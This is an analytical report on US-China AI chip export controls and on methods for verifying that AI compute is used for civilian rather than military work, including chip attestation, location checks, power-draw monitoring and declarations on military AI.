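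The H200 has nearly seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20, whose export Washington had halted nine months earlier. Military use doesn't explain why the limit rose so much. BIS says the conditions are meant to keep China's advanced computing from exceeding American capability or supply, so the new limit protects the American lead in computing.

The total TPP of a product sent to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received, so if they had received a million H200s, China could receive at most 500,000. Exporters must also show that the sales won't delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment. Exporters have to confirm that no military user will get the chips or access them remotely, and name any remote users from China and seven other places. The US government also collected a 25 percent tariff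 by routing the chips through the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

For months, hardly any chips were shipped. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July that exports had been "minimal". Beijing had also been blocking imports. It let the first deliveries through to ByteDance and Tencent in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). American licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that this meant Hong Kong, which lacks the power to run them.

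Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them there. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that she did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. In early December 2026, a licensing policy for H200s existed, but Nvidia was not using it.

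Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 workstation chip may take the H200's place. China's industry ministry has asked ByteDance and Alibaba how many they want, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China weighs allowing ByteDance and Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips* (2026). Some executives expect the chip to fall outside the American export limits.

### What the chips are for

The promise that H200s will have no military use depends on what "military end use" means. American rules define it roughly as building goods into a military item, or using them to help operate, maintain, develop or produce one. This definition works for an engine, which ends up in a particular vehicle. But a chip might be used to train a general-purpose model with a thousand customers, including a shipyard that builds both ferries and frigates. The exporter would have to predict how the shipyard would use the model before the chip left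 the country.

Laboratory tests in the United States can confirm how fast a chip is, but not what it will run in Shenzhen.

The January rule also tries to control the models trained on exported chips. If a buyer rents out its H200s, the exporter must verify that nobody will pass model weights trained on them to an undisclosed user without BIS permission. Read literally, this would stop a cloud customer from publishing an open-weight model, which a PLA unit could otherwise download.

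In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* exempted "commercial recommender systems", which choose products or videos for people, from its new limits on renting chips. BIS reasons that these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. But the exemption leaves out drug discovery, translation and weather forecasting, which are just as civilian. It also depends on what the chips are doing now, and an owner could switch them within hours from ranking videos to training a general model, so this kind of exemption works only if someone can check the workload.

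### Who the buyer is

Officials can list dangerous buyers instead of judging how a product will be used. But a short list of arms makers would miss many of the PLA's suppliers, since the CSET contract study found about 250 repeat vendors that declared no state ownership. A listed company can also buy through a subsidiary. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions to the affiliates of listed companies in September 2025, then suspended the extension for a year that November (BIS, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2025).

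For advanced chips, BIS relies mainly on where a buyer has its headquarters. Since November 2023, a company headquartered in China, or with an ultimate parent there, has needed a licence wherever it is located, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. BIS restated this in guidance on 31 May 2026. Liu (2026) reports in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* that Beijing criticised the guidance, while lawyers saw it more as a clarification than a new restriction. The headquarters test is easier to apply than a test of military ties, but it does not distinguish consumer app makers from missile designers.

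The test also fails when a buyer hides its parent company. In April 2026 the House Select Committee on China described smuggling networks and shell companies that obtain restricted chips, according to MLex's *US House committee warns China maintains pathways to procure AI chips* (2026). CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed, and says some of the chips may have gone to China.

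The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip and its supporting equipment draws 1.5 kilowatts, that is about a million chips. This is one firm's estimate of a hidden trade and could be well off, but even a tenth of that many chips would be a large supply.

None of this evidence shows who used the chips. Smuggling may favour the buyers the controls are meant to stop, because a listed company with foreign investors has a lot to lose from it, while an army has its own intelligence service and little to fear from an American fine.

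### Controls on model weights

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *AI Diffusion Rule*, which gave model weights their own category on the control list, 4E091. The category covered models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. A cluster of 30,000 H100s running at 40 percent of full speed would take a little over three months to perform 10²⁶ operations.

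The category left out open-weight models, since a file that anyone can download cannot be recalled through licensing. It also left out closed models weaker than the best open one, so a closed model would have stayed controlled only until an open one overtook it. If open-weight models trail closed ones in general ability by as much as British testers estimated for hacking, a new closed model would have lost its controlled status within about seven months.

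A threshold based on training compute also becomes outdated as training methods improve. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as many operations to reach a given level of skill. A model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2025 could then be matched in 2027 with about 1.1 × 10²⁵, well below a threshold of 10²⁶. Officials could keep lowering the threshold, but developers are also spending more on training, so a lower threshold would soon cover many ordinary commercial models.

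The number of operations used to train a model doesn't indicate its purpose, either. The threshold would cover a huge model trained to generate films but not a small one trained to find warships in satellite images.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026. The withdrawal removed the category for weights, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

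### Renting chips and copying answers

A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia doesn't import them, so controls on shipments to China don't apply. The November 2026 rule, which took effect on the 19th, is meant to close this gap. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to a significant amount of compute. Data centres already doing this have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers have delayed or cancelled since the rule took effect, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

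Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for "significant" at a total TPP of 12 million, in one data centre or several linked ones. That is about 760 H200 chips, which at 40 percent of full speed would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The limit is therefore a real obstacle to training a leading model from scratch.

The export rule hardly hinders adapting an existing model for an army. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. Fine-tuning a model of 70 billion parameters on a billion tokens of military text would take 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations, which the same 760 chips could do in under half an hour. The export rule does much more to hinder building new general models, which have the widest civilian use.

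A developer can distill an American model without renting a chip from an American company. It can collect the training answers through ordinary accounts, as some Chinese military researchers have done. A billion tokens of answers take up about four gigabytes, roughly the size of a film. *China Gets Restricted AI Chips Via Smuggling, House Panel Says* (Pearson, 2026) reports that the House Select Committee accuses China of extracting capabilities this way through "industrial-scale fraud". Controls on chips and weights can't stop it, because neither has to move. The American company can close suspicious accounts, but a request for help with code or mathematics looks much the same whoever sends it.

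### Whether slowing a rival is enough

Defenders of the controls can accept nearly all of this. If nobody can separate military AI from civilian AI, a government can still restrict the compute that both need without defining either. In September 2022, three weeks before BIS issued the first chip rule, Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain fundamental technologies.

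The controls do seem to be having an effect. ByteDance wants about a million RTX PRO 5500s because Huawei and other domestic suppliers can't meet its needs, and a company with enough good chips would have little reason to order so many workstation parts.

The value of the delay depends on how the leader uses it. In the earlier example, the leading state needed 12 months longer than its rival to put a new model to military use. If a control extended its lead from six months to nine, the rival would still field the model first, though defenders might have three more months to repair their software. Delay helps more against forces that need huge amounts of compute and years of conversion than against hackers.

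Critics of broad controls worry that a rival that loses access to chips for its hospitals and factories as well as its army may conclude that the controls target its economic growth. American documents make that conclusion easy to draw. Morrison Foerster describes the controls as an effort to limit China's compute for "military and civilian purposes". The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which announced the AI Diffusion Rule, warned of cyber attacks and mass surveillance, but also called it essential that "the world’s AI runs on American rails".

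This defence of broad controls is coherent, but anyone who uses it can no longer claim that the controls are aimed at military AI, or use that claim to reassure China that its civilian growth is safe. Narrower controls might be more reassuring, but they would let more compute reach the PLA. A government that fears a decisive Chinese advantage may reasonably accept the loss of trust that broad controls cause. If it mainly fears hacking, the same controls delay the threat less and damage trust just as much.

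A broad ban also deprives the United States of information. A company that buys H200s under the January rule has to disclose its security arrangements and remote users, but the US government gets neither disclosure if the company buys Huawei chips instead.

### How Beijing reads the controls and writes its own

The Chinese government presents the controls as an attack on China's economy. The day after BIS announced the remote-access rule, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused the United States of "unjustifiably suppressing the development of China's high-tech industries", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said Washington had stretched the idea of national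 security.

Beijing would probably object to any control, however narrow, so these statements are weak evidence of what its leaders believe. Its limits on H200 imports are better evidence, because Washington was willing to sell the chips and Chinese companies were short of compute. Beijing may have feared depending on American chips, or it may simply have wanted to protect Huawei's sales.

China has also struggled to define military AI. In October 2025 it announced export controls on rare earths, metals that chipmakers and arms makers both use, and said it would individually review exports for AI research with potential military uses. It didn't define "potential military uses", which could cover most general-purpose AI. It suspended the measure a month later.

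A draft from October 2026 would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of restricted and banned exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of AI agents that serve national defence. This definition by end use may work for Chinese officials, who can find out which agents their own armed forces rely on, but American officials could not apply it to the same agents.

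The draft also covers 12 solar technologies, which have much less to do with weapons. The commerce ministry says the revision is routine and not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). An American official could doubt that claim as easily as Guo doubts Washington's explanations.

EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that China's draft rules distinguish transferring a technology from providing access to it, and leave some digital services outside the controls on large models. Foreign customers could therefore keep using some Chinese AI services without receiving the underlying technology. A month later, the United States took the opposite approach and began to treat large-scale access to its chips much like a shipment.

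## Certifying civilian use of AI chips

An export official could start checking a buyer's promises with attestation, the signed statements that some chips already produce about themselves. Data-centre owners use these statements to find machines with outdated or altered software. A state that wanted to convince a rival that its AI was civilian would also have to prove where its chips were, how many it had, what kind of work they did and what the work was for.

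### How attestation works

The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip and issues a certificate showing that the key is genuine. When someone asks for a report, the chip computes short fingerprints of its settings and its firmware, the built-in software that controls it. Changing even one line of firmware would change its fingerprint completely. The chip signs the fingerprints with its key and sends them to a verifier, which checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with approved ones. The verifier can also send a random number for the chip to include, so the owner can't reuse an old report.

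Nvidia offers this to customers through Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service that became generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest (2026). Nvidia says that a program on the customer's servers collects the signed measurements and that the company's verification service returns a pass or a fail. Fleet Intelligence can attest only chips from the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which excludes the H200, an older-generation chip that Washington agreed to license for China.

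Intel runs another service that can check reports from some Nvidia chips, so a customer doesn't have to rely on Nvidia for the result. But Nvidia still made the keys, and both companies are American, so officials in Beijing might trust neither.

Passing the check shows that a chip is genuine and has approved firmware. A chip with that firmware can run a weather forecast or a warhead simulation, and the report would be identical for both.

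### Where the chips are, and how many

TechInformed, citing Reuters, reports that Fleet Intelligence also estimates a chip's location, partly from how long its messages take to reach Nvidia's servers. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it can be at most 500 kilometres away, because the signal travels both ways. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. An owner can delay an answer but can't make it travel faster than light, so a quick answer is good evidence that a chip is near an approved place, provided nobody has copied its key. A slow answer is only weak evidence that the chip is elsewhere, since the network may just be busy.

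As of mid-November 2026, American law did not require such checks. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to have some way of detecting whether advanced chips are diverted. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including location signals and periodic on-site audits, and would give the department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, sensibly objects that owners could prepare for audits held at regular intervals.

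Congress was considering adding the bill to its annual defence act, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The chip industry's American trade association had called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could track its chips. He had nothing in writing, but Nvidia's later conduct supports his account. Nvidia first announced Fleet Intelligence as an optional service, but on 30 November it said it would require non-American "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use the service to verify where their chips are.

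Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. SemiAnalysis's smuggling estimate implies that about ten times that number have reached China illegally. Attestation can prove only a minimum number of chips. If 10,000 different keys respond, the owner has at least 10,000 chips, but it may have others on which it never installed the software.

### What kind of work they did

Researchers have concentrated on distinguishing training, which produces a new model, from inference, which runs a finished one. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed an influential scheme for catching secret training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights it was working on, and the developer would keep a full record of the training. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and re-run parts of the declared training to check that it produced those fingerprints.

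Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a more ambitious proposal. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned three reports on them in 2025. The first, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), describes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor. Everything going in or out of the chip would pass through this "guarantee processor", which could sign statements about the chip's work or refuse to run work that broke agreed rules. The second, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), covers ways of both fitting the equipment to existing chips and building it into new ones. Commercial chips already have some of the features, but the full design remains a proposal.

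Rivals would have to trust the guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, doubt that today's commercial security hardware could withstand attack by a state, and expect governments to worry about hidden weaknesses in anything a rival designed. One solution they propose is for each bloc of countries to supply its own processor, with the device locking if the two processors disagree. Both blocs would still need to trust the enclosure around the processors.

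Inspectors could measure a chip from outside instead of trusting its electronics. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded about 23 hours of activity. A program learned the pattern of the declared work, which was running a language model and sitting idle, and flagged anything that looked different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among the declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

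One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if the same rate held across a data centre with 10,000 chips, inspectors would get more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The monitor can also miss hidden training, with no sign that anything is wrong, if the owner was secretly training a model when inspectors recorded the declared work as a baseline.

Other researchers have trained classifiers on labelled examples to distinguish AI training from inference. Kimpson reports that two such studies from 2026 reached 97 and 98 percent accuracy, but that detection fell as low as 43 percent against one disguise that was missing from the classifier's examples. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) questions whether these classifiers would work between states, because a government might accept much slower training to disguise it.

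A power meter for the whole building would be less intrusive than a sensor on every chip. Training a large model makes power use rise and fall about once a second as the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used this rhythm to detect at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. The best disguise they found escaped detection over a full day in 13 percent of runs, but in small-scale tests it took roughly two to four times as much compute to get the same result. All the power readings came from simulations, and other work with a similar rhythm would also be flagged as training. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same researchers, found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much hidden computing a site could be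 doing, and that re-running declared work tightens the limit considerably.

Even a perfect test for whether chips are training a model would miss much of what a rival fears. An army using a finished model to sort intelligence reports and a shop using one to answer customers are both running inference, and a monitor that treats text generation as normal would probably flag neither. The monitor would be more useful for warning a rival that a state was training a new model, whoever the model was for.

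### What the work was for

Suppose a national weather centre declares three forecasting programs and proves, with signed records, that its chips ran nothing else. The proof could be strong, because a site with a short, fixed list of programs is the easiest kind to certify. But the records would not show whether the forecasts went to farmers or to a fleet preparing an invasion, because the programs, the data and even the results would be the same in both cases.

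Aarne and Petrie accept this limit. They write that "maliciousness" usually depends on what someone does with a result rather than on the computation itself. They also doubt that a chip could detect whether it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs.

Sometimes the inputs reveal the purpose, such as a map of foreign radar sites given to a route planner. A guarantee processor could in principle sign a fingerprint of the map, but inspectors would learn nothing from the fingerprint unless they had seen the map or had a list of forbidden maps to compare it with. They would also need to know who the customers were and what they did with the answers, and the chip doesn't hold that information.

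Fujimoto and Benz (2026) observe in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI has no test for harmful outcomes comparable to the physical measurements arms inspectors have relied on. Kimpson's sensor is a step towards such a test, but it identifies only the kind of computation.

| What the state wants to prove | Main evidence | Strength | Status in late 2026 |
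|---|---|---|---|
| The chip is genuine and its firmware approved | Signed report | Strong, if the rival trusts the manufacturer and verifier | In commercial use |
| The chip is near an approved place | Signed, timed reply | Fairly strong when the reply is quick | Nvidia service available; American law still a bill |
| The state has declared all its chips | Factory records, inspections, spying | Weak without a shared register | Proposed |
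| The chip was running a model, not training one | Signed logs, current sensors, power meters | Promising in the laboratory | Prototypes and simulations |
| The work was civilian | Data, customers and use of results | Weak | No technical method |

### Checking a sample of jobs

Inspectors can't study every job a large data centre runs, so they would have to choose some at random. If a share *m* of the jobs is military, inspectors can recognise a share *r* of those, and they check *n* jobs, the chance of catching at least one is:

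1 − (1 − m × r)ⁿ

Suppose that 1 percent of jobs are military and inspectors check 300. They also mistake 0.5 percent of civilian jobs for military ones.

| | Inspectors recognise every military job | They recognise a tenth of them |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catching at least one | 95% | 26% |
| Average number caught | 3 | 0.3 |
| Average number of false alarms | About 1.5 | About 1.5 |

The second column is more realistic for general-purpose AI, because most military jobs would be requests for code, translation or planning that a civilian might also make. In that case inspectors would get about five false alarms for every real discovery. To restore the 95 percent chance, they would have to check about 3,000 jobs, which would produce about 15 false alarms.

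An alarm would therefore be weak evidence until someone investigated it. At an entirely civilian site, the chance of at least one alarm in 300 checks is about 78 percent. At the site with military jobs, it is about 84 percent if the unrecognisable military jobs set off alarms as often as civilian jobs do. The likelihood ratio is about 1.07, so an alarm would raise suspicion from 20 percent to only about 21 percent, no more than seeing the data centre did. To learn more, inspectors would have to read the flagged jobs, most of which would belong to innocent customers.

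Sampling also requires a complete list of jobs, because an owner could leave the military ones off. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the traffic between a data centre and the outside world, so that inspectors could compare the record with the owner's list.

Testing a sample of devices is more likely to catch large-scale cheating than small-scale cheating. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one in every 1,000 finished flexHEG devices in great detail. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the tests would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one, but with 100 the chance would be under 10 percent. Small-scale cheating still matters because a single compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful model.

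### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

A host that expects inspectors to read its customers' jobs faces the disclosure problem that Vaynman and Volpe described. Daley argued in August 2026 that better technology can make this problem worse. He imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare every training run above a certain size, so that neither can surprise the other. Monitors would want to know how many chips each side has, how they are connected and how heavily it uses them. The same facts would show how quickly a state could mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work.

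AI would help the monitors extract more from the data. Analysts might learn how often a laboratory runs experiments from a long series of harmless-looking attestations, especially if they combined it with satellite images and job advertisements. The host would also worry about what future AI might find in the stored records. It would therefore share less, and its rival would become less certain and ask for more access.

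A simple example shows how this could shrink the room for agreement. Suppose each state values the reassurance it gets from monitoring at 10 and the secrets it loses at 8, so each gains 2 by agreeing. If better analysis raises the value of the reassurance to 12 and that of the lost secrets to 11, each gains only 1. Daley says only that a stronger monitor can have this effect, and with other numbers the gain could as easily grow.

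Politics could also drive the cycle. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt was acceptable and did not come from seismology. Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody could verify it.

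Daley calls his main remedy filterability. Monitoring equipment should separate the answer to the agreed question from everything else, and the host should be able to check what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. Kimpson's sensor, for example, takes almost 200,000 readings a second. A host might fear that these would reveal more than whether it was training a model. A sealed version that deleted the readings and reported only alarms would be easier to accept, provided the host could confirm the deletion.

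Daley also wants experts trusted by both sides to test ways of cheating and publish how likely each is to succeed, without publishing instructions. He recommends that governments, companies and scientists test equipment together before anyone negotiates a treaty. An international group of seismologists did this for nuclear tests, but it took two decades, and Daley thinks AI would need much shorter rounds. He expects these measures to slow the cycle but not stop it, since some information will always leak and governments can't use a technical test to decide how much doubt to accept.

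The cycle would probably be worse for an agreement about civilian use. In Daley's example, monitors have to measure the size of a training run. To judge whether a job was civilian, they would need to see its data and know who the customers were, which a host has more reason to protect than the size of a run.

### Undeclared chips

These methods apply only to chips that inspectors know about. Aarne and Petrie propose an international register of advanced chips, starting with a count of existing ones based on manufacturers' records. Inspectors would visit factories and data centres at random, and intelligence agencies would look for secret sites. Aarne and Petrie think the count could be nearly complete, because a few large companies own most of the chips. But they concede that proving no secret government data centre exists would be very hard, and that a state could divert chips and report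 them missing.

Even small gaps in a chip register could matter. If a country had 10 million advanced chips and inspectors lost track of 0.3 percent, 30,000 would be missing. If those were H100s, they could reach the AI Diffusion Rule's training threshold within months, and adapting an existing model for military use takes far fewer. A register could therefore make it difficult to build a leading model in secret, but it would do little to prevent a country from secretly adapting an existing one for military use.

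FlexHEGs could reduce the danger from missing chips if they enforced rules as well as reporting on use. A stolen chip might stop working unless an agreed authority kept renewing its licence. If changing the rules required every party's signature, a state couldn't quietly drop them after the inspectors left, which would partly address the worry about later conversion. But the rules could only cover things a chip can detect, such as the size of a training run, and a chip can't detect military purpose.

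### Declaring military sites instead

Aarne and Petrie suggest that states may not need to verify civilian compute at all if their intelligence agencies can identify the military sites that matter. Building on this, two rivals could each list the data centres that do their military work and promise to do such work nowhere else. The two states would leave hospitals, banks and film studios largely alone. At the listed sites, flexHEGs might prove a few specific facts, such as that nobody had run a training job above an agreed size. A site could stay cut off from outside networks and release only a signed statement of those facts.

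This would spare most companies from inspection and make some evidence much clearer. An engineer's report of military work in a commercial data centre reveals little today, but it would then be evidence of a broken promise. The agreed list would create a distinction like the one that missile silos happened to create.

The United States would have to change a lot to comply, because its armed forces rely on commercial cloud companies. The government-owned data centres that the Pentagon wants would make it easier to separate military from civilian computing. But an attacker could use a list of military data centres to choose targets. Iran struck Amazon's sites in the Gulf without such a list, and a government might reasonably refuse to give a rival the addresses. It might also see an advantage, because a credible list would give an attacker less excuse to bomb the data centres that banks use.

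A country could still use its civilian chips for military work in a war, and Aarne and Petrie note that some dangerous military uses may not need a site that is easy to detect. The models at the listed sites would probably have started in unlisted commercial data centres, so its rival would still have to watch the civilian industry to judge how capable the next model would be.

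## Declared limits on military AI as a signal of intent

A state that won't tell a rival where its military data centres are can still promise to limit what its armed forces do with AI. Whether the promise should change the rival's mind depends on what the state would lose by breaking it and whether anyone would notice.

Suppose a hostile government expects to gain 10 if a false promise makes its rival relax, and to lose 30 if the rival catches it. Lying is worthwhile as long as the chance of being caught is below one in four. Unless rivals can detect a breach and would punish it, hostile governments will promise almost as readily as peaceful ones. If 95 percent of peaceful governments and 90 percent of hostile ones would make the promise, a rival that saw a 20 percent chance of hostility should lower its estimate only to 19 percent after hearing it.

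None of the main declarations on military AI sets a penalty, and a rival would struggle to see a breach of any of them.

| Declaration | Who supports it | What it limits | Could a rival see a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political declaration, 2023 | The United States and 54 others, but not China | How armed forces test, oversee and operate AI | Rarely, because each state audits itself |
| A Coruña summit text, February 2026 | 45 states, but neither the United States nor China | Much the same | Rarely |
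| Lima statement, November 2024 | The United States and China | Who decides to use nuclear weapons | Probably not before a launch |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | The United States and China, by the American account | Who decides on major military action | Rarely |

### Principles that each state checks for itself

The United States launched its political declaration on military AI in February 2023. Steene and Jenks (2023) explain its terms in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Steene, a Pentagon official, helped develop the declaration. States that endorse it agree to test military AI rigorously, train the people who use it, have senior officials oversee the most consequential systems, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration covers military payroll software as well as weapons,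 and it isn't legally binding.

One measure calls for development methods and data that a state's "relevant defense personnel" can audit. Steene and Jenks add that the measure was not meant to give outsiders the same access. Endorsing states also promise to release "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures, but each state decides what is appropriate. A Chinese analyst who suspected the Pentagon of skipping tests would have no way to check.

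The analyst could learn more from American policy. Steene and Jenks cite the senior reviews required by Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, as an example of the oversight they have in mind. The White House has told the Pentagon to rewrite that directive. A rewrite needn't breach the declaration, but a rival that reads the new version will learn what American commanders may now do.

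Following the declaration could still make everyone safer, because a faulty weapon might start a war nobody wanted. But it may not reassure a rival, because thorough testing and well-trained operators also make a drone swarm more effective.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The United States and China both endorsed the text from The Hague in 2023, but only the United States endorsed the Seoul text in 2024, and neither endorsed the one from A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) from RSIS, a Singapore research institute. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that 35 of the 85 countries attending the A Coruña summit signed at first. The list in the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Ministry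 of Foreign Affairs, has since grown to 45 countries, including the nuclear powers Britain, France and Pakistan.

According to Just Security, China objected in Seoul mainly to wording about human involvement in nuclear decisions. The A Coruña text omitted that subject, so that objection can't explain why China stayed away in 2026. RSIS points to worsening US-China relations and to friction between the US and Europe over Greenland and other matters.

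A refusal to sign is weak evidence of hostile plans because governments have many other reasons to refuse. In 2025 every nuclear-armed state voted against a United Nations resolution on AI and nuclear risks or abstained. Signing the 20 principles agreed at A Coruña would also have committed a government to little, since they aren't binding and encourage states to share information about oversight only "where consistent with national security".

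### Human control of nuclear weapons

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* (2024) reports that China's official summary made the same point.

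Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, acknowledged that neither side had given up much. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI. He also distinguished the statement from arms control, which deals with how many weapons a state has and where it deploys them. He answered "No, obviously not" when asked whether the incoming Trump administration had given any assurance that it would carry out the agreement.

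Washington may still have learned something from the statement. Two months earlier, China had declined to sign the Seoul text, which called for human control of all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons (Fortune, 2024). A government that accepts wording it has been resisting gives up at least some useful ambiguity. But Beijing may have preferred to make the promise to Washington alone, and Sullivan declined to explain the change. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) reported that no follow-on talks had taken place by May 2026 and urged the two governments to have experts work out what human control means in practice.

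If both governments keep their word, neither has to fear that a machine will on its own launch the other's missiles. Each can still use AI to look for the other's missile submarines and mobile launchers. Finding them would threaten the rival's ability to retaliate, even if a human gave the order to attack.

### What the two sides said after Shenzhen

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same sentence he said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and he later spoke of "no major military operation" being launched without a human, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

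The first of these promises would rule out a single drone choosing a single target, while the others might allow it. Bessent didn't define "major", and it isn't clear whether a cyber attack on a power grid would count.

China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention military decisions. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". That could include weapons, but it could equally refer to a civilian system that escapes its operators' control. Neither government published a text of the military commitment, and neither has explained how it would work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out nine days later in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

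An unwritten promise is easier to break, because the two sides can disagree about what they promised. If an American drone killed someone without an operator's approval, Washington could say that the action wasn't major, and Beijing could say the same of a Chinese drone. China already uses a narrow definition in the related debate over banning autonomous weapons. Breaking Defense notes that Beijing tends to count a weapon as autonomous only if it has no human oversight and can't be shut off once released. China can therefore support a ban that would cover almost nothing an army would want to build.

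The two leaders had made more concrete progress in Washington in September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and says the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that both governments announced the incident channel.

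A channel like this could help a state interpret an event, even if it reveals little about a whole programme. CNAS gives the example of an autonomous drone ship colliding with another country's ship. The drone's owner could call at once to explain that the software had failed. A hostile owner would give the same explanation, but it would be harder to use for a third collision.

### Why human involvement doesn't limit capability

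An army could keep every version of the Shenzhen promise and still become far more dangerous. American forces struck about 340 targets a day in Iran with a system that lets officers order the strikes, so the campaign probably met Bessent's standard. One officer approving every target around the clock would have had about four minutes for each. China could build ten times as many drones, and the United States could train a much better hacking model, without breaking the promise.

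Human approval is also the easiest limit to remove, since a government could secretly order a drone fleet to fire without it. From the outside, a drone that waits for an operator's approval looks the same as one that doesn't.

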